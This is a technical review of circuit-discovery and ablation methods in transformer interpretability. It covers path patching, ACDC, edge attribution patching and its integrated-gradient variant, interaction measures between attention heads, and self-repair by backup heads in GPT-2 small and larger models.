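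One test of the standard account of induction heads used a two-layer model without MLPs. In this account, the induction heads' queries and values come directly from the token embeddings, and their keys come from a previous-token head. The score was the proportion of the two induction heads' effect on the loss that these paths could account for.

| Paths in the explanation | Proportion explained |
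|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| Also first-layer heads that pass on the token at the relevant position | 48.6% |
| Also matches on up to three tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
| Also head 1.5's tendency to repeat earlier words regardless of context | 73.5% |

The connections in the standard account are real, but they cover little more than a quarter of what these heads do on ordinary text. Even a high score would not guarantee that the list of connections is complete, as with faithfulness.

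### How many connections there are

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are 9,504 ways to pair a head with one in a later layer. Counting the later head's query, key and value inputs separately triples this to 28,512. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) also includes the embeddings, MLP layers and logits, and counts 32,491 connections, or edges, in total. There are far more complete paths through the model. Even without MLPs or separate inputs, a path can go through any of 12 heads or skip the layer at each of the 12 layers, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths.

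Working backwards avoids most of these tests. Trying every earlier head as a sender at each stage of the IOI search takes roughly 700 tests, each averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences. However, the search does not trace what feeds a component that it has failed to identify.

This manual approach is still in use. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) applies path patching to identify four groups of heads in sequence. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) first ranks heads by activation patching and then measures the connections between pairs. Selecting 20 heads, for example, would leave at most 190 pairs to test. But this shortcut can't find a connection if the first round missed either head, which may happen when several heads share a step.

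### ACDC: removing edges one by one

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the backward search with an algorithm called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC starts with every edge in place and visits the components from the output to the input. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the edge's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, and runs the model. If this increases the difference between the resulting predictions and the full model's by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise ACDC restores it. The difference is usually measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next words and is zero only if they are identical.

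On the year task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. On the IOI task, one run took eight minutes and kept nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. It missed the negative name movers. The paper is inconsistent about whether the nine include previous-token heads, so this run is poor evidence about the circuit's earliest steps. A much lower threshold recovered both negative name movers and previous-token heads, but also added heads that were not in the published circuit, including 9.2 and 11.11. Runs that kept over a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

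Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two pruning methods, using the published IOI circuit as the right answer. In the table, a score of 1 means a method perfectly separates the circuit's edges from other edges, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Using KL divergence | Using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Learned mask over components | 0.823 | 0.707 |
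| Michel and colleagues' gradient score, adapted to corrupted prompts | 0.789 | 0.836 |

ACDC's lead depends on the metric. With logit difference, a pruning score from 2019 recovered the circuit better than ACDC did, probably because ACDC, as set up here, discards any edge whose removal raises the logit difference, including those of the negative name movers. Some of the small circuits it produced had logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model on these sentences. Setting edges to zero instead of using corrupted prompts also lowered ACDC's score with KL divergence from 0.869 to 0.539.

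The benchmark may also count some real edges as errors and some edges that do nothing as correct. Wang and colleagues had described connections between groups of heads, so Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one group to every head in the next and added the MLPs. The resulting circuit had 1,041 edges and reached a logit difference of only 3.24.

### One gradient for all edges

ACDC needs a separate run for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP):

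edge score = (sender's corrupted output − sender's clean output) · (gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver's input)

The dot product estimates how much the metric would change if only that edge were corrupted. The outputs come from two forward passes and the gradients from one backward pass. One backward pass is enough because a receiver's input is the sum of its incoming edges, so those edges all have the same gradient.

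In the toy chain, the squaring step has a slope of 4 at the clean value of 2, so EAP scores the edge into the MLP at (1 − 2) × 4 = −4. The true effect is −3. EAP scores the direct edge from the layer 2 head to the layer 9 head at zero, which is correct when the MLP is frozen.

Errors in real models can be larger. When a four-layer model completed Python documentation, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in true patching effects and were, on average, about twice the true size. Syed and colleagues nevertheless found that EAP recovered published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. A rough estimate can still rank the important edges near the top. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges improved results on the Python task.

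Edge attribution patching (EAP) can't use KL divergence as its metric. On the clean prompt, the intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

### Averaging the gradient between two prompts

A zero gradient can also hide an important edge when the metric is logit difference, because the output may be flat near the clean prompt and fall only further away. Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients to address this. It mixes the token embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in different proportions, usually in five steps, runs the model on each mixture, and averages the slopes. For the edge into the MLP in the toy chain, the blended inputs are 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2. The average slope is 3.2, so the estimate improves from −4 to −3.2.

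EAP and EAP-IG also differ on the toy OR gate, where EAP scores both edges zero. EAP-IG corrupts the whole prompt gradually, so both inputs shrink together. At the blends with 20% and 40% of the clean prompt, the output has started to fall and its slope with respect to each input is 1. At the other three blends, the slope is 0. Each edge therefore scores −0.4, and with more steps each score approaches −0.5. The sum then approaches −1, which matches the drop in output when both edges are patched together, although patching either edge alone doesn't change the output.

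This may help explain a puzzling result from Hanna and colleagues, who tested six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's estimates of patching effects were not consistently closer to the true effects than EAP's. However, they correlated better with those effects (above 0.8 on every task), and EAP-IG often found more faithful circuits. Hanna and colleagues scored a circuit's faithfulness as 0 if it behaved like the fully corrupted model and 1 if it matched the clean one.

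Integrated gradients didn't help on the IOI task. With logit difference as the metric, the faithfulness of both EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8. On the year task, EAP-IG's circuits were about 0.1 more faithful than EAP's at small sizes. On the task of naming the country of a given capital, the gap was at least 0.2 at every size.

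The gaps were largest on two other tasks. In one, the model must name the category of a word, such as "gems" for "diamonds". EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit at 2,000 edges, while EAP's circuit of that size was only half faithful. In the other, the model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, and EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had ranked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low. Without that edge, many selected heads had no connection to the input, and deleting those heads left the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty.

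Scoring edges has a clear advantage over scoring whole components, because keeping a component means keeping all its connections. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures the gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, averaged over many circuit sizes. In results reprinted in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the average gap on Llama 3.1 was 0.08 for EAP and 0.41 for a method that applies integrated gradients to whole components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes EAP-IG as generally the strongest automated method on this benchmark. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) instead trains a mask over the edges, which requires optimisation but does not rely on a gradient at the clean prompt alone.

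### Keeping token positions separate

ACDC and EAP usually give an edge one score for the whole sentence. But in the IOI circuit, an induction head matters at the second "John" and a name mover at "to". *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors caused by combining positions. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can have a total near zero, so the method misses it. An edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

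They measured both errors on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Preventing positive and negative scores from cancelling across positions changed 17.1% of the edges ranked in the top 1%, whereas using a different sample of sentences changed 3.9%. Ranking edges by their largest effect at any one position, instead of their total effect, changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between samples.

Their method, PEAP, scores each edge separately at each position, along with the connections between positions that attention creates. To estimate the effect of a corrupted key at "Mary" on a name mover at "to", PEAP recalculates that head's attention with the corrupted key and multiplies the change in the head's output by the gradient at that output. It therefore computes the softmax exactly and approximates only what happens afterwards. On the year task, PEAP needed orders of magnitude fewer edges than EAP for similar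 faithfulness.

The number of edges to score grows with the length of the text. For a 15-token sentence, GPT-2 small has nearly half a million edges within token positions, plus those between positions. Scoring them all is feasible with gradients but would be very slow with a separate run for each edge.

Sentences of different lengths create another problem, because the fifth token may be a name in one and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and combine scores by span. A language model can write and apply the labels. When it was also given information about which tokens most affected the studied model's output, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so the method suits sentences with a common structure better than free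 text.

### Reading connections from the weights

Weights offer a way to look for connections without running any prompts. Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score for each pair of heads:

composition score = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

W is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, and R is the matrix the later head uses to read that output into its queries, keys or values. The bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high if the earlier head writes mainly in directions that the later head responds to strongly.

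A link that uses only one direction can have little effect on this score. Suppose each matrix uses 64 equally strong directions out of 768. If the directions are random, the score is about 0.036. If one direction that the earlier head writes perfectly matches one that the later head reads, and the rest are still random, the score rises only to about 0.039. Merullo and colleagues avoided this problem by using singular value decomposition to split the matrices into single-direction pieces, then scoring each piece separately. In the example, the matching piece scores 0.125, while a typical random piece scores 0.036. This let them find the one- and two-dimensional channels between duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name mover heads.

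In 2026, Yamagiwa and colleagues used a different measure for pairs of heads, the projection kernel. It compares the spaces that two sets of weights span and ignores how strong each direction is, so a few very large weights can no longer dominate the result. The kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two spaces. For GPT-2 small's heads, it ranges from 0 (no shared directions) to 64 (the same space). Random spaces would score about 5.3, and the single perfect match in the example would raise this to about 6.2. Like the full composition score, the kernel adds up all the directions, so it doesn't replace Merullo and colleagues' decomposition for finding a narrow channel.

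None of these scores shows that the model uses a connection. Duplicate-token head 3.0 has a channel to S-inhibition head 7.9, but it has no duplicate to detect in a sentence without a repeated name. Even when the earlier head writes in the right direction, it may do so at a token that the later head does not attend to. Other components may also cancel the signal, or the later head may already attend so strongly to one token that a small change in its query makes no difference.

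Analyzing the weights can also miss connections that the model uses, such as the one in the toy chain, where an MLP transforms the signal between the two heads.

The two approaches work best together. The 1,051 links that Wang selected in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* are few enough to test individually by path patching. Head 4.11 stood out on that map for its links to the induction heads' keys, and it is one of the two heads whose effect path patching had already traced through those keys in the IOI circuit.

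## Measuring how one component's effect depends on another

Path patching shows whether one component's output reaches another. It does not show how much either one's effect depends on the other. To measure that, a researcher removes each component alone, then removes both, and compares the drops in the metric:

pair interaction = joint drop − (drop from removing A + drop from removing B)

Three toy models, each with two components, A and B, show how to interpret the result. Each model outputs 4 when intact and 0 when both components are missing. In the first, A and B form a chain in which only B reads the number A writes, and only B writes to the output. In the second, A and B are substitutes that each supply a 4, and a later step outputs the larger number. In the third, A and B are independent, and each adds 2 to the output.

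| Arrangement | Drop without A | Drop without B | Joint drop | Pair interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Substitutes | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Independent parts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Removing both A and B causes the same drop in all three models, but the sign of the interaction differs. The interaction is also the change in A's drop when B is already missing. It is negative in the chain, where removing A has no effect once B is gone, and positive for the substitutes, where removing A has an effect only if B is gone.

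A negative value doesn't prove that the components form a chain, because two parallel components give the same three drops when a later step needs both, as in an AND gate.

### Removing and restoring give opposite signs

The signs reverse if the researcher starts with both components missing and restores them. In the chain, restoring either component alone gains nothing, while restoring both gains 4, so the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains by 4. With the substitutes, restoring either one gains the full 4 and restoring both gains no more, so the joint gain is 4 less than the sum of the separate gains. The signs reverse in every model because both calculations combine the same four outputs with opposite signs.

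Researchers also use the word "redundant" in conflicting ways. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, removed pairs of heads from Gemma-2-9B on prompts that made it agree with people at the expense of accuracy. They call two heads redundant backups if removing both has a smaller effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. But if two heads back each other up, removing both from an intact model should have a larger effect than that sum. For heads 22.3 and 18.5, the joint effect was 0.002 and the sum was 0.015. At least one head must therefore have had an effect of 0.0075 or more alone, so removing the other as well undid most of the damage, which removing a backup would not do.

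The metric also makes the comparison harder. It is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the removal, which is never negative and, for small changes, grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads shift the logits identically and their effects add, removing both gives four times the divergence of removing one, or twice the sum of the two separate divergences. If they shift the logits in opposite directions, the joint divergence can be zero. Heads whose effects add can therefore produce any ratio of joint to summed divergence from 0 to 2, and all six reported pairs fall between 0.16 and 1.74. Logit difference avoids this problem because it keeps the direction of each effect.

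### What noising includes and denoising leaves out

A similar calculation applies to one component and the rest of the model. Suppose a later step multiplies the component's output by a number from elsewhere in the residual stream. On the clean prompt, the component's output is 2 and the other number is 3. On the corrupted prompt, both are 1.

| Run | Component | Rest of the stream | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
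| Clean | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Denoised | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Noised | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues combine these four outputs as follows:

- denoising effect = denoised − corrupted = 2 − 1 = 1
- noising effect = clean − noised = 6 − 3 = 3
- bypass interaction = clean − denoised − noised + corrupted = 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2

Adding the first and third lines cancels the denoised and corrupted outputs and leaves clean − noised. So in every model

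noising effect = denoising effect + bypass interaction

The bypass is everything that reaches later layers without passing through the patched component. The residual stream always provides one, because patching a head doesn't change the vector its layer received or the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. For an MLP, the bypass is the residual stream vector that the MLP read. Later layers receive the sum of the patched output and the bypass, and their nonlinear steps can make the effect of one depend on the other.

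Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect" because it includes only what passes through the component while the bypass stays corrupted. They call the noising effect the "natural indirect effect", a name Judea Pearl originally gave to the denoising effect. The pure effect still depends on context. If a researcher swaps the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the noising effect becomes the pure one, with its sign reversed, and the interaction stays the same.

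The bypass interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, so it is positive for an AND gate and negative for an OR gate. Its sign is the opposite of the pair interaction's.

### How large the interaction can be

In the multiplication example, the interaction equals the change in the component (1) times the change in the other number (2). Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version for smooth models:

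bypass interaction = δ_M · H · δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in the bypass. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. The noising effect is the slope of the metric, added up as the component changes and the bypass stays clean. The denoising effect adds up the slope over the same change with the bypass corrupted. Their difference depends on how much the slope changes as the bypass changes, which the second derivatives in H measure.

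The formula also gives an upper limit:

size of interaction ≤ (length of δ_M) × (length of δ_B) × (greatest curvature in the region)

The interaction is therefore small if the component or the bypass barely changes, or if the later layers respond almost linearly. Large changes can produce a large interaction, but they don't always. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually shifted the outputs of six IOI heads from clean to corrupted, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the outputs had shifted.

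The limit helps explain why noising and denoising agree on some tasks and not on others. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the heads' noising and denoising effects was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. It was 0.919 on the IOI task with the names swapped, 0.603 on a gender-bias task, 0.513 on the year task and 0.509 on the IOI task with three unrelated names. The correlation was much lower in some larger models, at 0.15 on the IOI task with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 on the year task in GPT-2 XL.

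In an early patching study, Vig and colleagues (2020) assumed there was no interaction after finding nearly equal effects in both directions. Their prompts differed by only one pronoun, so an interaction was unlikely to appear. Close agreement between the two directions doesn't make a prompt pair better, either, since the swapped names that produce it also prevent noising from revealing the induction heads.

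Removal and patching can also disagree when a researcher treats two components together. Khemais zeroed two sites in different layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then compared the effect with how much patching the same sites had restored. The two scores differed in all five cases, by 0.224 to 0.852. The interactions between the two sites were also clearly different from zero.

### Interactions in the IOI circuit

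Vaidyanathan and colleagues used these two effects to rank the IOI heads, with corrupted prompts that contained three unrelated names. The table lists some of the values as logit differences.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Bypass interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
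| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, because nothing else in the model supplies "Mary" in that run. Corrupting it in a clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294, because other heads still supply the name. For heads 8.6, 5.5 and 4.11, corrupting has the larger effect, because restoring them can't help when there is no "Mary" to copy.

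The denoising effect varied a lot between sentences. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, its standard deviation was larger than its average, so a single pair of prompts provides little information about a head.

A bypass interaction also doesn't identify which other heads are responsible. To identify them, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions between pairs of heads, including all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. All 36 were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The strongest was between heads 8.6 and 5.5. Removing 5.5 reduces performance by 1.082 in the intact model, but by only 0.579 when 8.6 is already removed.

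If an early head worked only through the four S-inhibition heads, and the contributions of those four heads were additive, its four pair interactions would sum to exactly the negative of its own noising effect. The sums of the published figures are close to this for most heads.

| Early head | Noising effect | Sum of its four pair interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.181 | −0.147 |
| 0.10 | 0.172 | −0.181 |
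| 2.2 | 0.059 | −0.060 |
| 3.0 | 0.544 | −0.446 |
| 4.11 | 0.451 | −0.495 |
| 5.5 | 1.082 | −1.013 |
| 5.8 | 0.106 | −0.223 |
| 5.9 | 0.380 | −0.402 |
| 6.9 | 0.443 | −0.520 |

Head 5.8 is the main exception, with a sum about twice its effect. The sums leave out interactions among three or more heads, and errors in opposite directions could cancel. Still, they support the path-patching account, in which these nine heads act mainly through the S-inhibition heads.

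All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had positive interactions, up to 0.630, although these heads are not substitutes. Removing negative name mover 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 when S-inhibition head 8.6 is already missing. Removing 8.6 therefore halves the harm that 10.7 does. The interaction is positive because harm counts as a negative drop in the logit difference. A researcher therefore has to check whether each component helps or hurts before interpreting the sign.

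### Groups, and the rest of the model

The largest interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report is between the whole circuit and the heads outside it.

| Heads replaced | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Replacing every head did less damage than replacing only the circuit, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. The other heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is working but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is replaced, so the interaction between the two groups is about −2.52.

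When all 144 heads carry information from the unrelated sentence, nothing about Mary or John can reach the last token, so the logit difference should average about zero. Replacing only the circuit leaves it roughly 1.1 below that, which means the remaining heads raise the logit for "John" relative to "Mary". If removing a circuit reverses the behaviour, a researcher can't attribute the whole drop to the circuit's own contribution.

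Some pair interactions in the year task were also unexpected. Earlier work had described GPT-2 small's first four MLP layers mostly as a chain, which would make their pair interactions negative. MLP 0 has negative interactions with each of the next three. But the interaction between MLP 1 and MLP 2 is +0.216, because removing MLP 1 lowers performance by 0.374, removing MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, and removing both lowers it by 1.107. MLP 2 also has a positive interaction with MLP 3 (+0.134), although MLP 3 was expected to depend on it. Two components can be connected and still do overlapping work, and their interaction measures only the net effect of the connection and the overlap.

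### Separating substitution from dependence

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, report two numbers for each pair of heads instead. They chose ten heads from the IOI circuit and ran GPT-2 small with all 1,024 combinations of those heads present or missing, replacing each missing head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. For each pair, they compared the gain from restoring both heads with the sum of the gains from restoring each alone, in all 256 combinations of the other eight heads. The largest surplus is the pair's "synergy" and the largest shortfall is its "redundancy". Because they restore heads instead of removing them, a chain counts as synergy.

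| Roles | Pairs | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |

The first three rows match the chain in the published circuit. They also match the negative interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found between early heads and S-inhibition heads, after accounting for the opposite sign convention. Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 are substitutes, as expected if both send information about the repeated name to the S-inhibition heads. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs of heads that share a role as mainly redundant, but their figures show more synergy than redundancy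 in both groups of such pairs.

Each score is a maximum over 256 contexts, so one unusual combination can determine it, and random error tends to push it up. The scores also depend on which heads are included. In a larger run with 26 heads, 23 of them from the published circuit, redundancy between name movers slightly exceeded synergy (0.236 against 0.203).

The full set of combinations also shows how much a single head's effect can vary. When the other nine heads are missing, restoring S-inhibition head 8.6 raises the logit difference by 0.467. Depending on which of the nine are present, the gain ranges from 0.320 to 1.815.

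Whether patching finds heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 depends on where the experiment starts. Restoring any one of them with the other nine missing gains nothing, so Aghilar and colleagues conclude that ordinary patching almost misses them. However, noising the intact model ranks all three among the top 12 of the 144 heads.

### Why pairs are not always enough

Some dependencies among three components can't be detected by restoring one or two at a time. Aghilar and colleagues use a model with three binary inputs that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If even one input is replaced with a coin flip, the output is right only half the time. Starting with all three replaced, restoring one or two doesn't improve the output, but restoring the third makes it always right, so the scores for individual inputs and pairs are all zero. They prove that some standard interaction measures return zero for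 each pair in this model, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as scores of ±1/4, which look like ordinary pair interactions.

A researcher who removes inputs from the intact model would notice this dependence at once, because removing any one of them ruins the output. The difficult case for removal is three substitutes, any one of which is enough. Removing one or two costs nothing, and removing all three costs 4. Writing D for the drop, the three-way interaction is

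D(ABC) − D(AB) − D(AC) − D(BC) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

This gives 4 for the three substitutes, although all their pair interactions are zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the drop from removing any group equals the sum of the drops from removing each member alone, plus the interactions of every subset of two or more members.

GPT-2 small contains an example close to this extreme. Backup head 11.2 lowers the logit difference in the intact model, and its interaction with name mover 9.9 is only +0.008. Its interaction with all three name movers as a group is +0.596, which is enough to turn it from a harmful head into a helpful one. Its bypass interaction, +0.002, is too small to indicate this change.

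In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) found large joint effects in small transformers that learned to sort lists of numbers. Each transformer had four layers, with four heads and one MLP per layer. Ye looked for components that had high gradient scores but seemed unimportant when removed alone, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. Removing these components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one model, removing them one at a time raised accuracy slightly, but removing them together lowered it from 73% to zero.

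Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure divides the joint drop by the average drop for one component, when it should divide by the sum of the individual drops. The models had about 3.5 such heads each, so if Ye removed them all at once, the individual drops would add up to roughly 11 points and the ratio would be about four. The joint drop also varied from 10 to 73 points. In one model it was 14 points against an average of 9 for single removals, which is less than the sum for any two components.

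Ye attributes the joint damage to components that compensate for one another. The damage could also come from the metric, which counted an answer as correct only if the whole sorted list was right. Several small errors in the logits could each leave most answers correct but make them wrong when combined, even if the errors simply added up. Under either explanation, the gradient scores were less misleading than they first appear, because they ranked these components highly and the joint test confirmed that the group matters.

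### Narrowing the search

Testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impractical. Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in about 21 minutes on one processor, including all five random seeds. Each extra head doubles the work, so 26 heads would take about 2.6 years at the same speed. GPT-2 small's 10,296 pairs of heads are still manageable, but it has 487,344 groups of three. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three.

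Grouping heads by role sharply reduces the number of combinations. The IOI circuit's seven roles have only 128, and removing the name movers as a group reveals the change in head 11.2. But researchers need to know the roles first. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that automated methods could find heads with similar functions and group them.

Heads can also be grouped by the links between them. Wang tested five induction heads in each of several models, along with a larger community of linked heads. Removing the five destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the improvement that the models get from seeing a block of text a second time. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the whole community destroyed 97.1%. But that community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and removing a comparison group spread over the same layers destroyed 90.5%. About half of the comparison group's heads also belonged to the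 community, so the test can't show whether the links identify the right heads or whether removing so many heads from those layers would have done the damage anyway.

Sampling random sets of heads does not require grouping them first. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) switched off random sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. It then trained a set of decision trees to predict accuracy from the remaining heads, and extracted the interactions from the trees. An advantage over removing pairs from an intact model is that some random samples also lack the heads that can substitute for a given head. Choosing which heads to keep with the tree-based fit preserved more accuracy after pruning than choosing them with a purely additive fit.

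The method relies on the assumption that when many components interact, smaller subsets of them also interact. This assumption fails for the model with three binary inputs. Butler and colleagues found that it usually held for words and image patches, and that the trees did worse in simulations where it failed. They also examined only three neighbouring layers at a time (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), so they could not have found interactions between distant layers.

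Some tasks don't require measuring interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) used 300 evaluations to fit a separate score for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, to find the five most important for school mathematics. Removing those five did about as much damage as removing five that ProxySPEX had found using 500 evaluations. This suggests that additive scores can find a few heads whose joint removal matters, even though such scores can't measure how the heads depend on one another. The comparison doesn't show which method is better in general, because ProxySPEX searched only 96 heads and had a tenth of its usual number of evaluations.

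## Backup heads and self-repair: when removal changes what is being measured

Backup head 11.2, which helps only when all three name movers are missing, is an example of self-repair. When a researcher removes a component, later components read a residual stream that lacks its output and may write something different. In self-repair, this restores part of the lost behaviour within the same forward pass, without any change to the weights. Removing either the component or its substitute alone therefore changes little, as in an OR gate, so both look unimportant.

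In a toy model, head A adds 4 to the right answer's logit. Head B, in a later layer, reads A's output and writes 4 minus that number.

| Heads removed | A writes | B writes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs match those of two substitutes that each always supply a 4, so the pair interaction is +4 in both cases. But here B writes nothing until A is removed. A greedy pruning method that removed A first would return a working circuit that relies on B, which contributes nothing in the intact model.

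### The backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They removed all three known name movers together, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the model with those heads removed and selected the eight heads with the largest direct influence on the logits.

Before the removal, four of these eight heads resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. "Backup" therefore describes what the heads do on this task after the removal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) points out that, on more general text, some of them move names even when no heads have been removed.

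In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the three name movers' outputs to zero and measured how much the backup heads took over. The table shows each group's direct contribution to the logit difference.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

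The model lost a direct contribution of 2.52, but its logit difference fell by only 0.28. The backup heads' contribution rose by 1.11 and that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16, so the backups account for only about half of the recovery. The other 133 heads include the two negative name movers, which probably explain much of that group's increase.

Removing the eight backups alone lowered the logit difference by 0.30, about as little as removing the name movers. Removing all eleven heads together lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67).

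### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts asking for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention layer at the last token with that layer's output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's total and direct effects on the logit of the model's top answer.

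*The Hydra Effect* reports that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. The total effect was expected to be at least as large, because removal deletes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later steps. Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. This response is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation.

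At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, where the relationship was strongest, the direct effect of the ablated layer explained 92% of the variation in the response. Almost all of that response came from MLP layers, so much of the recovery was not due to another attention layer taking over. The method is also of little use for studying repair of early steps, because early layers have almost no direct effect to restore.

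Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model repairs itself despite being trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, although dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that can work without them.

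### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on general training text, in models from several families including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

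Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, but the repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components restored more than the head had contributed, so removing the head made the right answer more likely. An average repair rate therefore can't correct a head's score on a particular prompt.

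Rushing and Nanda also observe informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be subject to self-repair. This fits the high ranks of these heads under noising in the IOI circuit. Single-head removal may therefore be more reliable for some early heads than for the heads that write the answer. However, Rushing and Nanda measure only direct effects, and most of an early head's influence is indirect.

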